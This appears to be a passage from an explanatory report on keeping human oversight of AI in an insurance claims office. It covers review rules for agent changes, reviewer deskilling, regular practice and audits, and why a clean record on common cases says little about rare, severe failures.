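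IMDA recommends a lighter review for small changes to an agent's instructions and a full review for a new model or a change in autonomy. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may need a new risk assessment immediately. IMDA adds that small changes can have larger effects as a system becomes more complex, so the office should still run a few stored cases after a minor edit.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) includes an engineer's account of what can happen without such a rule. Engineers extended the autonomy of a $5 million underwater vehicle without first repeating the controlled tests. During a trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The mistake was survivable because the stop worked and the trial took place in a controlled environment.

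Loosening oversight can also be hard to reverse, because reviewers who stop checking cases lose practice. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation that relies on an automated checker and decides how much human skill to maintain. With their best checker, the organisation detected 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when it first failed. With a weaker checker, the organisation kept its staff in practice and detected 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. These figures come from a model, but the risk is plausible enough to test. Every quarter, the office could have its reviewers decide some claims without the software.

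The nuclear industry already requires regular practice. In the United States, licensed reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before they return. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI, with the minimum practice based on the detection rate the organisation needs.

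### From approval to monitoring

In March and April 2026, Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecommunications, defence, banking and energy about the use of generative AI in software. Nearly all said that keeping people in the loop was the current default. Many expected oversight to loosen, with people moving from in the loop to on the loop, but few organisations had made that change. The engineer who worked with underwater vehicles supported human approval at first and wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

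Other evidence suggests that most organisations still keep people closely involved in the work. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 68% of them ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Human evaluation was the main check on quality in 74% of the systems.

In some workplaces, better technology won't be enough to change the form of oversight. A defence architect told Bosch and colleagues that national law, rather than the technology, was the limit, because it requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. A bank's own policy required a person in the loop for every AI system.

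At one government's digital service, AI was already doing more than the organisation could check. About 94% of development staff used generative AI daily while managers were still writing the rules. Bosch and colleagues propose that an AI system's authority should match the organisation's ability to test, contain and supervise it, because too much authority is dangerous and too little wastes the effort spent on safeguards. The advice is sensible, but 18 interviews can't confirm it. The researchers found many participants through their own contacts and recorded what people expected rather than how many errors followed.

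IMDA advises organisations to audit human oversight regularly to check that it remains effective. A quarterly audit would suit the claims office, because its test with seeded errors takes 64 working days. The office should also run an audit before any move from approval to monitoring, and another afterwards, because watching a stream of claims is a different task from approving them one by one.

### What a clean record can't prove

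A good record on common cases is weak evidence of how a system will handle rare, severe ones. Suppose the system handles 3,000 independent cases without a serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.001. So at 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit.

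The claims office handles 3,000 claims in three days, but only about 12 come from families whose homes are uninhabitable. Twelve cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. The office would need three years without a failure to show from experience alone that the system stays within its limit of 1 failure in 1,000 for these families, and the supplier will probably replace the model before then.

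Even 3,000 severe cases may provide less evidence than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent. If they all come from dry years, they provide almost no evidence of how the system handles a flood, when it could get hundreds of similar claims wrong at once.

The office can learn faster by testing the system on old and invented severe claims, including floods. It could run 3,000 in a day, but the results would be only as good as the cases and would miss any kind of disaster nobody thought to include. Until the system passes such tests, a good record on small claims, such as broken phones, is no reason to let it refuse severe ones, such as house fires.

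The same arithmetic applies when a person stays in charge. An adjuster who has decided 300 of these claims without a mistake could still be wrong on one claim in 100. The office can't prove that either the system or the adjuster meets its limit, so it also needs a protection that works when either one fails, such as temporary accommodation for the family.
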